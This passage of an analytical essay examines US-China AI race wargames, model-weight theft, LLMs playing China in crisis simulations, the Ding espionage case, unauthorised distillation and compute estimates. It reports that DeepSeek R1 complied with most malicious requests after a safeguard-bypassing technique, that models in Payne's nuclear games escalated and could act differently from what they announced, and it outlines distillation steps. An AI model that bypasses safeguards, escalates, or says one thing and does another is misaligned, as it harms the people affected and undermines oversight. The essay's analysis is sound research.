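That result may overestimate the value of additional chips. If China had reached AGI first with much less compute, it would probably have found a better method. If that method needed little compute, more chips might help less than the calculation assumes. Weights also don't fully reveal the method behind them, so American researchers might be able to run the stolen model without knowing how to build its successor. Reverse engineering the method would therefore be at least as important as the theft.

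A stolen model would also have the same flaws as the original. If it were misaligned, American officials would be relying on a dangerous system they hadn't trained, possibly without its development records. CNAS includes large-scale misalignment or loss of control among the five main ways AGI could affect the balance of power. A government planning a theft would need a secure place to test the copy and would have to decide how long to test it while China kept using the original.

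Washington would also have to know that China had succeeded. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI might not be a single event or an observable one. The players in Two Moonshots couldn't tell whether an American company had reached AGI, even though the company wanted to convince them. A Chinese company might keep its result secret or exaggerate it. Some Chinese developers publish their models openly, and Americans can download those, so theft matters only for models that China withholds.

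Stealing a Chinese model gives the United States a copy without depriving China of the original, whereas sabotage can slow the Chinese programme but gives American companies nothing. According to quotations in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes discusses sabotage through physical infiltration and cyberattacks, and describes missile and bomb attacks as the most dangerous option. He thinks cyberattacks on an AGI system might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

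Mazarr discusses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which every state expects its rivals to sabotage an attempt at AI dominance. This expectation is supposed to discourage such attempts. A policy of theft would instead discourage racing by making second place less of a disadvantage. Sabotage and theft could also conflict, because an operation to damage a Chinese system might reveal or destroy the access that spies needed to copy it.

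CNAS recommends that the government run an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. Preparing to steal from a government while negotiating with it isn't unusual, but being discovered could damage the talks. An exercise could explore this by having Chinese negotiators learn of the American plan halfway through.

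In Stokes's account, a country with AGI would still have to find tasks that the system did better or more cheaply than the alternatives, and then turn the results into wealth or power, before it could dominate its rival. If that took several years, Washington would have time to copy or match the technology by other means, and the case for a risky operation would be weaker. If the advantage came within weeks, an operation that took months to prepare might come too late to prevent it. Theft is most useful between these extremes, when there is time to contest the advantage but not enough for ordinary research to catch up.

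### The 2022 Situation Room exercise

The US government has run at least one exercise of its own on the AI race. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, organised one in the White House Situation Room with officials from several agencies. The officials considered what could happen in an AI arms race with China, from trade wars to military conflict and possibly AGI, and how the government would respond.

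The details and results are classified, but Sullivan revealed one assumption in a January 2026 interview with The Verge, *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Asked whether private companies' interests won out over the government's in any scenario, he said his team had assumed American export controls would continue and hadn't considered that the United States might roll them back. President Trump had since allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Sullivan conceded that the omission might have been "a failure of imagination on my part".

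His admission concerns American policy, which the participants presumably understood far better than China's. They could have tested the assumption easily, for example by having one group plan for a future in which a later president relaxed the controls. The interview doesn't make clear whether anyone played China, whether a model was stolen or what advice came out of the exercise. It also doesn't show that the exercise influenced the Biden administration's chip policy.

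Sullivan also strongly criticizes the policy change. He thinks China's main constraint is chips, not electricity, money or talent. If he is right, $200 billion is a poor measure of the danger in Two Moonshots, because the same budget would buy much more AI research if China could freely import advanced chips than if it had to rely on smuggled and domestic ones.

### What two turns of advice leave out

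Two Moonshots gives players a budget and a deadline for China's programme but no figure for its compute. Players may have made their own assumptions, and one who pictures a Chinese programme with a tenth of America's chips has less reason to worry than one who pictures near equality. RAND could measure the effect of these assumptions by giving two sets of groups the same briefing, except that one set is told China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute and the other is told 40 percent. If both sets gave the same advice, compute would matter less to decision-makers than it does in *AI 2027*. Two-hour exercises suit this comparison because RAND can repeat them often.

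The second turn of RAND's Robot Insurgency is also the same whatever players recommend in the first. Suppose that a group blames China in the first turn and recommends sending forces to the Taiwan Strait, then learns a week later that rogue AI agents were responsible and asks Beijing for help. In a game with adjudication, American ships might already be in the strait, Chinese forces might be on alert, and Beijing might suspect that the story about rogue AI was an excuse.

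Players can recognise such a mistake when they look back at their first answers, but they do not learn how hard it would be to undo. The format therefore tends to hide the harm from acting too early. It also hides the harm from waiting, because a group that spends the first turn gathering evidence suffers no extra attacks as a result. RAND could add a short third turn in which a facilitator works out the results of the group's own recommendations. This would take more time and depend on the facilitator's judgement, but it would at least show players a possible consequence.

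In September 2026 the Communist Party newspaper Global Times published an attack on the CNAS report, titled *Military strikes on China's data centers?*. The newspaper compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It noted that the founders of CNAS included Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Asia policy at the White House, and warned that the think tank's ideas could enter official policy. Its criticism focused on military strikes, although the report also covers theft and diplomacy.

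A newspaper article can show how an American list of contingency options might look to the other side like a sign of what Washington intends, though it isn't a reliable guide to what Chinese leaders think in private. If Chinese officials read such a list that way, preparations for theft or sabotage could lead China to strengthen its security, hide its projects or threaten retaliation long before an American president approved anything. Players who all represent the United States can miss this, since they know that a contingency plan isn't a decision. In Red Kraken, an AI agent played Beijing, so the American players at least faced an opponent that could respond to their moves.

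## Who plays China: human players and language models

Whoever plays China has to decide what Chinese leaders want, know and fear, and the result of a game can depend on those decisions. Suppose a Chinese team learns that an American company guards its new model poorly. A player who thinks Chinese leaders expect superintelligence within a year will probably try to steal the model. A player who thinks they mainly want AI in factories and hospitals may wait for a good open-weight model. One who thinks they fear losing control of AI may offer the United States a treaty, as the Chinese side did in "Optimal China".

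Some experimental evidence suggests that assumptions about China change what American players do. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 48 teams of national security experts a crisis near Taiwan. The researchers randomly told each team that China wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and the teams' responses differed accordingly. The researchers also varied the accuracy of a new American weapon and the training of its crew, but neither had a statistically significant effect on the experts' responses. China appeared in the experiment only in a written briefing.

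### Does Beijing think it is in a race?

In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China analyst Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously as a technology to spread through the economy but don't share Silicon Valley's focus on AGI. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, agreed that "race" oversimplifies the rivalry. But he thought competition was more deeply built into Chinese policy, while Americans more often used the idea of a race to justify policies they already wanted. The two would probably give different briefings to a team playing China.

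Other sources disagree more sharply about China's view of the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the race story. CSIS, however, interpreted a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as declaring that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story takes hold. Whether a briefing is right could therefore depend on whether the game is set in 2026 or 2029.

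The Chinese government's goals also affect how useful a stolen model is to it. A government that mainly wants to automate factories and offices can use the model for years, while one that wants to reach superintelligence first will soon be limited by its shortage of compute. Most of the exercises described so far assume a goal closer to superintelligence.

### Chinese participants

Searches in October 2026 found no published account of an AI race exercise with Chinese players, though such exercises may have taken place in private. The closest public examples are unofficial talks between experts, known as Track 2 dialogues.

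The best-documented dialogue, run by Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), began in October 2019. It had gone through 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brookings says one aim is to understand how each country reaches decisions about using AI in national security, which anyone playing China would also need to know.

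DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) covers a series of unofficial talks in which Chinese and American experts worked through simulated scenarios and did a tabletop role play about military AI incidents, using fictional countries. The fictional countries let participants speak without appearing to reveal their own government's plans, but they also mean the role play can't show much about how China would behave.

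The Brookings and Tsinghua group also published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told the state-run newspaper China Daily that comparing definitions helped the group see where the two sides perceive risk differently. Comparing definitions could also reveal whether the American and Chinese teams in a race game have different ideas of what AGI is.

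Chinese scholars who write publicly about the subject tend to favour cooperation. The June 2026 report from Tsinghua's CISS calls on the US and China to develop and govern AI together. It appeared a month after the two countries' leaders agreed to start an official dialogue, so it is better evidence of what Chinese institutions wanted to say in public than of what Beijing would do after stealing a model.

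A Tsinghua scholar has proposed joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI risks. Parallel exercises would be especially informative if groups in Beijing and Washington played the same game, with each group playing both countries. Researchers could then compare the China that Americans imagine with the one that Chinese players present. The Chinese players might still stick to the official line, particularly if they expected Americans to read the results.

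American organisers usually ask their own specialists to play China. In an earlier exercise about Taiwan for members of Congress, two defence experts from CNAS represented Beijing. The other players can ask such experts to explain a move, which makes their assumptions easier to discover. But two experts from the same think tank may well make the same assumptions.

### Red Kraken's three moves

In a CSIS exercise on 21 July 2026, an AI agent called Red Kraken played China, and members of Congress from both parties played the United States. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine, more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and studies of cyber strategy, including CSIS's own. A second agent helped Red Kraken by predicting American moves.

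The game was set in summer 2027, during a Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. Washington needed to move forces towards the island, and Beijing wanted to delay them. To win any of the ten targets, a side needed three more tokens there than its opponent.

Five of the targets were ports, freight rail, airports, roads and the systems that track ships. The other five were login credentials, public information, sensors, software that optimises logistics, and AI systems that could be tricked into following malicious instructions (prompt injection).

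| Move | Washington | Red Kraken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences over traditional and AI targets | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days |
| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed | Attacked ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, terminals and the government |
| 3 | Continued to defend a wide range of targets | Attacked undefended logistics software and the data it uses to forecast demand and schedule cargo |

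The game assumed that China had Mythos-level AI, but it did not include a race to build AI. Neither side could train a new model, buy chips or steal weights. Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members' participation, said afterwards that it was time "to gain a decisive American lead in the AI race", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The game does not show whether he is right, because it never compared a larger American lead with a smaller one.

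### Did the agent play like Beijing?

CSIS concluded that the game showed how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. The evidence in its article is that Red Kraken's attacks resembled real ones. Its first move resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group with long-term access to American infrastructure. Its second resembled the work of Silk Typhoon. Microsoft reported in 2025 that Silk Typhoon had tried to get into IT supply companies.

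CSIS had trained the agent on past Chinese operations, so some resemblance was likely. The resemblance shows that the agent can reproduce familiar tactics, but not that it can predict what Chinese leaders would do in a crisis they have never faced. The records also cover only operations that investigators detected and traced to China, and they come from a period without a war over Taiwan.

The token rule could also explain much of the agent's behaviour. Suppose each side has 20 tokens (CSIS's article doesn't give the real number) and Washington puts two on each of ten targets. An attacker that sees this needs five tokens to win a target, so it can win four by ignoring the other six. CSIS describes the agent as responding to the American moves in this way. Any competent player would look for weak spots, so the agent's shift towards undefended software doesn't show that it thought like a Chinese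 planner.

A stronger test would use operations that the agent hadn't seen. Researchers could train one agent on Chinese doctrine and operations up to the end of 2023, and give a second agent only general material on cyber strategy. They would then describe the circumstances of later Chinese operations and ask both agents to choose targets. If the first agent matched the real choices more often, the Chinese material would have improved its predictions. CSIS's article doesn't report such a test. Even a good result would apply more to hackers' choice of targets than to a decision about war.

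Red Kraken may still be useful for trying out cyber legislation before Congress passes it, which is one of the purposes CSIS proposes. A defence that fails against a competent attacker has a weakness whether or not the attacker resembles Beijing. The resemblance matters much more for questions about intentions, such as whether China would see an American troop movement as defensive.

### Language models compared with people

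In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, language models took the American role and nobody played China. The 48 human teams had 214 members with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia. They advised the President about a confrontation, set in 2026, between an American aircraft carrier group and small Chinese vessels. By the second move, a new weapon had misfired and killed members of the Chinese maritime militia.

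The researchers then had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) play the same game. Each model simulated a whole team's discussion and choices, and the researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did. The newer models simulated better discussions but matched the humans on fewer actions, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

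The remaining differences were important. GPT-3.5 was more willing than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels, and became even more willing when the researchers added the President's priorities, though one was to avoid escalating the crisis. The amount of simulated discussion also affected how aggressive the models were. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no statistically significant difference to the results.

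The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier game, held in December 2023, that also compared American teams. A human National Security Council and an AI one each responded to Chinese pressure on Taiwan. Games like these can show how a model differs from American experts, but not whether it would make a realistic Chinese opponent.

The newer study *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does include China as a role. It compared six models with students at American universities in four simulations. One simulation covered the US-China trade war and tensions over Taiwan, with teams for the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. In each round, every team chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists.

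In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33 percent. The lists had three to six options, so random choices would match about 17 to 33 percent of the time. The models' agreement with the students in the second round was therefore little or no better than chance.

The set-up may explain some of this decline. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas a model given the published prompt decides for every country and both rounds in one answer. However, models and students both chose more severe actions in the second round, so the models matched the general direction of the students' choices better than the individual decisions.

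Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed with the students 32 percent of the time in the first round, compared with 53 percent for Anthropic's Claude and 25 percent for Grok, another American model. Since Grok agreed even less often than Qwen, Qwen's low rate is weak evidence that a Chinese model makes choices closer to the Chinese government's. Chinese officials didn't play the game, so nobody knows which model would have come closest to them.

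All six models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and avoiding risk. Solopova and colleagues concluded that this could limit the models' ability to represent openly adversarial reasoning. That would be a serious weakness in a model playing a Chinese government that is considering theft or a blockade.

### When models play each other

In some of the best-known early work on models as players, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had ordinary language models act as countries in simulated crises and scored how much each one escalated, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) explains. Lamparth and colleagues summarise the result as a tendency to escalate and get into arms races. Those models are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

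*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced its own intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced.

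Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Full strategic nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. The models never used the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear action, its opponent de-escalated a quarter of the time.

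Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games that had no explicit deadline and won six of the eight that had one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

Many AI race exercises end when somebody builds superintelligence, which gives the players a deadline. If a language model playing China attacked data centres just before the end, it might be reacting to the deadline rather than to anything about China. The organisers could check by putting the same model in the American role and seeing whether it does the same.

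Models from the same three companies talked about stability and cooperation in the study by Solopova and colleagues, but regularly used nuclear weapons in Payne's games. Different model versions can't explain all of this contrast, because both studies used GPT-5.2. But the games were very different. Payne's players could win or lose territory and had an escalation ladder that ran up to nuclear war, while the students' simulations offered short lists of policies. One game is therefore not enough evidence to call a model peaceful or aggressive.

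*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests language models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses games to study theories of conflict and doesn't claim that the models behave like real states. Searches found no study in which language models played out the AI race itself. The closest was *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates how AI agents affect Chinese and American economic output but isn't a strategy game.

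### What a machine player can add

The main advantage of using language models is that organisers can rerun a game quickly and easily. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a system in which models can play every role and also adjudicate. It ran a short tabletop exercise in less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. Organisers can also change one sentence in the prompt and leave everything else the same, which is nearly impossible with human players because they remember the previous game.

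Hogan and Brennen did this with a dispute between two fictional countries. They told each leader either to avoid war at all costs or to pursue the country's goals even if that meant war, and ran each combination 20 times:

| Leaders | Runs with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Both avoid war | 1 of 20 |
| One accepts war | 4 of 20 |
| Both accept war | 14 of 20 |

The difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 couldn't. This appears to contradict the finding that pacifists and sociopaths played alike. A likely reason is that Hogan and Brennen gave national leaders explicit goals, while Lamparth and colleagues gave personalities to the members of a simulated team. An instruction about what Beijing wants is closer to an explicit goal, so it could have a large effect on a game. Whoever writes that instruction would then make the most important decision about China, just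 as a human player would.

Another argument for machine players is that they might find moves that experienced planners overlook. Black and Darken (2024), two researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggest this, citing the economist Thomas Schelling's point that nobody can list the things that wouldn't occur to them. Their research uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by playing, whereas a language model learns mainly from what people have written and so is more likely to repeat familiar ideas about China. Training a language model on Chinese doctrine helps only partly, because governments don't publish the discussions in which leaders decide whether to follow it.

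More runs don't correct an inaccurate portrayal of Beijing either. Suppose real Chinese leaders would attempt a theft in 20 percent of cases and a model playing them does so in 70 percent. A thousand runs would measure the model's rate to within about 3 percentage points, but as an estimate of what Chinese leaders would do, it would still be about 50 points too high. Human players can be just as wrong, but the large number of runs with a model may make the result look more reliable than it is.

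Language models make games easy to repeat, and organisers could make better use of this by having a model play several versions of China. One might want to reach superintelligence first, another to spread AI through the economy, and a third might fear losing control of AI. If American players recommended the same protection for model weights against all three, they wouldn't need to know which version was right. If they recommended a treaty against one and sabotage against another, organisers would next need to find out more about Beijing's aims. Chinese experts could help by identifying the moves they found least believable.

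## What is known about theft, copying and compute outside the games

People can compare the games' assumptions about thefts, chips and diplomacy with court rulings, company statements, chip counts and summit announcements, though nobody outside the Chinese leadership can check what it would do with a stolen model.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took some of its AI secrets while looking for business opportunities in China. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom networking component. Around the time he began uploading them, he was reportedly discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese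 company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The US Department of Justice said in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

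In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts but let the trade secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no evidence that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to pass the secrets to officials, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

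On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

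The Ding case proves theft, but not that the Chinese government directed it, as it does in most of the games. An engineer who steals to start a company may never give Beijing anything. Ding's files were also about building and running large computing systems, which could help a country get more out of scarce chips, whereas in a typical game China steals a finished model and is still short of compute.

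Ding's uploads also went on for almost a year, and he was still working at Google seven months after the last one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain notices the theft from it quickly enough for the President to retaliate. A game in which the victim learns of the theft a year later would be at least as realistic.

### Breaches at AI companies

Searches of the public record to December 2026 found no confirmed theft of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). A government that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, and the victim might too, so the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened.

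Outsiders have got into AI companies. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, describes several cases. UNN, citing Bloomberg, reports two more in *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

| Date | Reported breach | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An outsider took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 | OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff |
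| July 2026 | Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's main code repository | OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain its model weights |
| October 2026 | Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of bugging an executive conference room | He hasn't been tried, and the alleged link is to Saudi Arabia |
| October 2026 | The start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and seen staff discussing models | Anthropic says the data included business contacts and basic account records |
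| October 2026 | Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, reported two breaches | Hackers reached some partly built models in the first, but access doesn't prove that they copied them |

The Fireworks breach comes closest to the theft in the games, though a company that runs other people's models is a different target from a frontier model developer. None of these incidents proves a Chinese operation, but they make it easier to believe that a capable state could get in, especially as the Hacktron team was only three people using one of Anthropic's models.

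### How well companies protect their weights

The RAND scale in *AI 2027* dates from 2024. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer should be able to keep away from its weights:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
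| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

The difference between levels 4 and 5 matters in a race. If Chinese leaders believed that a stolen model could decide the race, they would give the theft top priority, so level 4 wouldn't be enough.

Companies' recent public statements are hard to place on this scale. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of The Indian Express' unnamed sources. These accounts describe effort, and outsiders can't tell from them which attackers the measures would stop.

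Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described staff warnings that began before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, made the same argument about AI companies in general. If he is right, a close race makes theft both more valuable and easier. The formal models described earlier omit this effect because they either treat safety and security separately or ignore security.

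### Distillation, step by step

A company can copy much of what a model does without touching its weights. In distillation, the developer of a weaker model usually works as follows:

1. It collects a large number of problems, often in one subject such as programming.
2. It sends them to a stronger model and saves the answers, including any step-by-step reasoning that the model reveals.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes. The stronger model can do some of this cleaning.
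4. It trains its own model to imitate the remaining answers, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning.
5. It gives its model harder problems and rewards it for good solutions. For a long task, such as translating a whole program into another language, the stronger model may have to do the grading.

The fourth step helps with the fifth because a model that can already solve some of the hard problems has more successes to learn from.

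Distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about distilling models without permission. CNAS calls this "adversarial distillation" when the copies go to a foreign adversary's developers.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House committee that month, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

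The US government then made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote that foreign actors were copying American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, though he named no Chinese model (The Decoder, *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six China-based companies of large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) also covers the warning.

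Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models. Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since many people say they trained their own models on others' work without permission. That may weaken the companies' moral case, but it doesn't change whether the copying happened or how much it helped.

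Some Chinese researchers have come close to confirming the use of distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, cites Wang Xiang of Fudan University, who said Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

### How much distillation replaces theft

CNAS argues that protecting model weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a company can guard its weights perfectly and still sell the answers that a rival trains its model on. American data centres produce those answers, so the rival uses less of its own compute. Once one Chinese developer has learned from an American model, others can learn from the Chinese model.

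Distillation can help a country stay close behind the models on sale, but it works only on models that outsiders can use, and that limit matters a great deal in the games. In *AI 2027* and the invented turn at the start, the company keeps its best model in-house to speed up research, so a rival would have to steal the weights or train a comparable model itself.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained about 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens in the supervised fine-tuning of its R1 model. A third of the extracted total would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, about 8 to 21 times as many as DeepSeek used. That is roughly one order of magnitude, though CNAS concludes that the difference would be orders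 of magnitude.

A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In limited measurements, Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved a model's scores on particular tests. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is reasonable, but a cheap shortcut can be worth taking even if it saves only a few weeks.

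For game designers, distillation is closer to the diffusion in Gan's model than to a theft. A facilitator could represent it by letting the Chinese team close part of the gap every turn, and letting the American company slow this down by delaying releases or giving up some customers.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to estimates in Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 paper on competition with China, American frontier systems are "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. The company acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. The estimates compare the intelligence of each country's leading models, not how many copies each country can run or how widely people use them.

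CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which uses software problems, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, since technical skills may be easier to copy. Alternatively, Chinese companies may have put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

Secrecy can make the American lead look smaller or larger than it is. If an American company uses a model in-house for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches it six months after the release, the real lag is nine months. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, so public tests may miss part of the American lead. Chinese developers that once published the weights of their best models increasingly keep them private, so open-weight models have become a less reliable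 measure of China's capabilities.

Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models and remove their safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. An open-weight release can therefore spread a dangerous ability to people who could never steal a model, an assumption built into the second turn of the European exercises.

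### Who has the compute

Most estimates agree that the United States has several times as much AI compute as China, but they count different things:

| Estimate | Result | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of leading chips' computing power | Chips they rent abroad belong to someone else |
| Chipmakers' roadmaps, 2026 | Huawei makes 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia | One year's output, not the chips already in use |
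| The same roadmaps, 2027 | The figure falls to 2 percent | Huawei's output can still grow if Nvidia's grows faster |
| A study that Anthropic cites | The United States has access to about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector | Applies only if Washington tightens its restrictions |

Anthropic cites the last three. The roadmap comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves. A ratio of 11 to 1 would give China about 8 percent of the two countries' combined compute, which is between Epoch's figure and the 12 percent of the world total that Dean forecast for 2027.

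The exact compute ratio has only a modest effect on the gap that reopens after a theft. In the earlier calculation, a sixfold advantage reopened a gap of about 7 months within a year. Under the same square-root assumption, an elevenfold advantage reopens a gap of about 8.4 months in that time.

Money appears to be a smaller obstacle for China than chips. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, while a leading training run costs hundreds of millions. That may rise to more than $1 billion by 2027, according to an Epoch AI projection that CNAS cites. A determined government could pay for several such runs if it could get the hardware. However, American companies have much more revenue and private financing, which matters more when they have to buy new chips every year.

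### Smuggled, rented and legally exported chips

Nobody knows how many banned chips reach China. In the largest case that Anthropic mentions, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips. Assuming that each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, that would be about 60,000 chips. Dean counted the equivalent of 10 million H100s worldwide in March 2025, so these chips would have made up about 0.6 percent of the total, or about 2 percent if each did the work of three H100s. China's whole share may be 5 percent, so that would be a noticeable amount.

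Chinese companies can also use banned chips without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. When Anthropic published its paper in May, US export law covered sales of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to change that, but the Senate hadn't passed the bill.

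On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on its own authority. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures again.

The US has meanwhile loosened its limits on legal chip exports to China. The Trump administration had already allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, and in November Trump suggested that the more advanced Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. An exercise that gives China a fixed share of compute for ten years therefore assumes more stability than American policy has had even within 2026.

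### Why the totals can mislead

The same race can look very different depending on whether one compares the countries' total compute, their largest projects or the compute they have available for running models. In an invented example, Country A has 80 units of compute, divided equally among four competing companies, and Country B has 10 units, all in one national project. Country A has eight times as much compute in total, but its largest project has only twice as much as Country B's.

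A country's lead in total compute may not give its leading company more compute for research. For example, Country A could have eight times as much compute as Country B, while A's leading company has 20 units and B's project has 10. If the company uses 60 percent of its compute to serve customers and B's project uses 20 percent, each has 8 units left for research. A's government can change this quickly by taking over the other companies' compute, as the President does in one ending of *AI 2027*.

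A country with scattered and smuggled hardware would find it easier to run a stolen model than to train its successor. A large training run works best on many chips with fast connections between them, usually in one place, while copies of a finished model can run in many separate data centres, often on older chips.

In 2026 China looked less like Country B than the games often assume. American agencies named six separate companies in their distillation warning, and CNAS describes the Chinese AI market as cutthroat. These companies split China's smaller supply of chips, so the largest Chinese project may be further behind than one would guess from the national total. A national merger, like the one in *AI 2027*, would pool their chips.

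### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

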